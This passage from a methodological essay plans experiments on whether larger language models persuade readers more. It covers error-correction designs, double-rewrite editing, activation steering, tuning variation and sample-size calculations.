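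The remaining method is to regenerate each message until it passes. This gives every model a full set of completed messages on every issue, so a small model's results no longer come mostly from the easy issues. But it still favors lucky drafts, so it is better for imitating a campaign that filters its drafts than for testing how well a model typically argues.

#### Crossing the versions with model size

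Correcting only the small models' messages would show whether errors matter, but not how much of the size advantage is left without them. For that, the same editor has to go over the large models' messages too, and chance has to decide which model and which version each reader gets. The results give two gaps:

gap as written = effect of large model's originals − effect of small model's originals

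gap after correction = effect of large model's corrected messages − effect of small model's corrected messages

If every corrected message scores 3 for task completion, the remaining gap in persuasion between large and small models estimates the controlled direct effect of size, which is the effect of size with task completion held at 3. For example, if correction raises a small model's persuasive effect from 3 points to 5 and leaves a large model's at 7, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.

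Methodologists call the 2 points that disappear the "eliminated effect." It combines the effect of size through better task completion with any change in the effect of size that depends on how readable the text is, and this design can't separate the two. But the design doesn't require assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both task completion and persuasion, which is the hardest of the adjusted slope's assumptions to satisfy.

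Political scientists use similar designs in surveys. If people rate Black and white judicial nominees differently, they may be guessing each nominee's party from race. Researchers can tell a randomly chosen group of participants the nominee's party and see how much of the difference remains.

Two weaknesses also apply to messages. First, a corrected message has to persuade as a clean message from the same model would have, which is doubtful if editing leaves the text uneven. Second, model size isn't randomly assigned, so researchers should still compare models only within families whose members were trained on the same text.

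### What a rewrite changes by accident

A language model is the obvious choice for editing thousands of messages, but it may change more than the errors. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews scored by an automatic model. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and in a simple before-and-after comparison, the opening vowel would have appeared to cause the lower score.

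Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o changes the review, then changes the rewritten version back, and they compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typos, so the typos can't affect the comparison. As they added more typos, the estimated effect of the vowel stayed close to zero with two rewrites but moved further from zero with one.

In a persuasion experiment, an editor would clean up a small model's message and then put errors back into the clean version. Readers would see one of these two texts, and any polish the editor had added would be in both. The method is sure to work if two conditions hold:

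1. The editor makes the same kinds of accidental changes in both directions.
2. Those changes add the same amount to persuasion whether or not the text contains errors.

Neither is very plausible here. An editor may supply a missing reason when repairing a confusing sentence, but has no cause to when inserting typos. And an extra reason helps little if readers can't follow the text. Reber and colleagues tested the method on scoring models and a sentiment classifier, so nobody knows how well it works with human readers.

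Researchers should therefore check what their edits changed. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) describes a method that compares texts with and without a treatment to identify which features the treatment altered. In tests where the treatment changed formality, punctuation or both, the method identified the right combination each time. If applied to corrected messages, it might show that they had also become longer or more confident in tone.

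After readers give their opinion on the issue, researchers could also ask them how clear the message was, because a message can pass GPT-4's legibility check and still strike people as muddled. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the property a writer uses from the property a reader perceives, and argues that estimating the effect of the first requires attention to the second. The readers' answers would show whether the editing worked, but the analysis shouldn't adjust for them, since people may call a message clear because it convinced them.

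#### Changing a model while it writes

Researchers could also alter the model's internal activity as it writes, instead of editing the finished text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into features people can often interpret. The researchers turn one feature up or down by a chosen amount and measure how strongly it appears in the output. With a suitable feature, a study could vary a trait such as the use of evidence in small steps while keeping the model's size fixed.

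Feldman and colleagues warn that this kind of steering is rarely "surgical". They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all three, steering the middle layers affected the target feature more strongly and regularly than steering the early layers, but made the text slightly less coherent. Steering meant to improve a model's arguments could therefore lower its task completion score.

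Feldman and colleagues explain why adjusting for everything else in the text fails if the adjustment uses a very detailed numerical summary of each text. The summary also captures the feature under study, so it reveals which version a reader got, and no text in one version has a comparable text in the other. A cruder summary misses some of the accidental changes. The researchers propose removing the part of the summary that tracks the feature before adjusting for the rest, which gave more accurate estimates in simulations.

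### Varying instruction tuning at a fixed size

Instruction tuning changes how reliably a model completes the task without changing its number of parameters. In the pilot, the version of Llama-2-7B with Meta's extensive tuning was not significantly more persuasive than the versions tuned on 10,000 examples, which is some evidence that heavier tuning adds little to that model's persuasiveness. But the pilot was imprecise, and it didn't test lighter tuning or other model sizes.

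A new experiment could tune each of several models on 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples, with a learning rate that suits its size. Some large models would often fail to complete the task because they had little tuning, and some small ones would complete it more often because they had a lot. This would weaken the correlation between size and task completion, so adjusting for task completion would reduce precision less.

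The useful comparison is between a lightly tuned large model and a heavily tuned small one with the same task completion score. If task completion itself persuades people, the two should be about equally persuasive. If the score is a proxy for skill in argument, the large model should be more persuasive, provided that this skill comes mainly from size.

But tuning might also teach models to argue. General-purpose datasets can include persuasive essays, and a set of 30,000 examples would contain more of them than a set of 300. Researchers could remove anything resembling an argument from the tuning data. They could also combine the two designs by correcting the messages of lightly tuned models and testing whether readers then respond as they do to messages from heavily tuned ones.

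Some models will probably be too small for any amount of tuning to help. That result would show that their failures come from a lack of parameters and not from an unsuitable tuning recipe.

### Scores with room at the top

Researchers could distinguish between models that already score 3 by measuring legibility as errors per hundred words and relevance as the share of sentences about the issue. They could also make the task hard enough that even the best models sometimes fail, for example by asking for 1,000 words that answer three specified objections.

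Skill in argument needs to be measured separately from task completion, because the experiment is meant to test the distinction between them. Raters could compare two messages on the same issue and choose the one with the stronger reasons. Each issue has 72 model-written messages, which make 2,556 pairs, or 25,560 across the ten issues. A language model could judge every pair, and people could check a sample. That sample should include many messages from small models, whose failures are the hardest to classify.

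Rating a message's strength is close to rating its persuasiveness, so it would help to measure countable features too. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes one approach to text as a treatment, which is to search for interpretable features that affect the outcome. Earlier researchers used it to find what in a candidate's biography influenced voters. Researchers could search for promising features in half of the published messages and test them on the other half, so that chance patterns wouldn't count as evidence. They could then write new messages that differ in those features and show them to new readers.

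Adjusting for a finer score would still overcontrol when estimating the total effect of model size, and a more accurate score would remove more of that effect.

### What the readings predict

The following table gives the predictions for three of the designs, again treating each reading as the whole truth.

| Design | Result to examine | Confounder | Mediator | Proxy for skill in argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
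| Correct the errors in small and large models' messages | Gap between small and large models | Closes | Closes | Mostly remains |
| Vary tuning in models with the same training text | Gap between small and large models at a given amount of tuning | Little or none | Present until both complete the task reliably | Remains after both complete the task reliably |
| Rate argument quality among messages that score 3 | Link between quality and persuasion | Weak | Weak | Strong |

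Separating the confounder and mediator readings requires comparing models that differ in size and little else, because the readings differ on why larger models complete the task more reliably. Correcting messages can't separate them, since it tests whether task completion changes opinions, which it does under both readings. The tuning design makes the right comparison if the models learned from the same text. The strongest version would train models from scratch in several sizes, which is affordable for small models, where most of the failures occur.

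### How large the experiments would have to be

Effects vary between messages by the same model with a standard deviation of 3.42 points. With 30 messages per model, this variation alone gives a model's average effect a standard error of

3.42 ÷ √30 ≈ 0.62

The difference between two such models has a standard error of 0.62 × √2, or about 0.88 points. A true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or about 2.5 points here, to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Even with unlimited readers, 30 messages per model would give only about a 20% chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

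Real experiments also have a limited number of readers. The calculations below assume that answers on one issue have a standard deviation of 25 points after adjustment for party, ideology and political knowledge. This seems reasonable, since the fit statistics published by Hackenburg and colleagues imply about 30 points for all ten issues together without those adjustments.

With the original numbers of readers, the difference between Qwen1.5-7B and Claude 3 Opus would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. That would give about an 80% chance of detecting the 4.7-point gap that the fitted line implies, and about a 9% chance of detecting a 1-point gap.

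The next table shows what it would take to raise that chance to 80%. The last column assumes that researchers also ask each person's opinion beforehand and that this halves the standard deviation to 12.5 points.

| Readers per message | Messages per model | Total readers for two models | Total readers with a prior opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 2,140 | 21,400 | 6,700 |
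| 12 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 9,300 |
| 81 | 304 | 49,300 | 34,600 |

(The message counts are for the 25-point standard deviation. With a prior opinion, fewer messages are enough.)

Showing many messages to a few readers each is more efficient than showing a few messages to many readers. Even so, without a measure of each reader's prior opinion, comparing just two models at 12 readers per message would take about 24,000 people, almost as many as the whole original experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £8 an hour, so if each person took five minutes, the comparison would cost about £16,000 before fees.

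Larger effects take far fewer readers to detect, because the required number of readers falls with the square of the effect. If correcting a garbled message adds 4 points, about 1,500 readers would be enough to detect the gain, with 12 readers per message. It is therefore easy to test whether errors matter, but hard to test whether a larger model still has a 1-point advantage after correction.

Models of the same size differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 0.98 points, so comparing two models precisely also doesn't establish an effect of size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point average difference between small and large models, researchers would need about 15 of each, even if they measured every model perfectly. The number needed ranges from one to about 50 of each size across the 95% interval for the variation between models. Comparisons within families may need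 fewer models if much of the variation comes from differences between developers.
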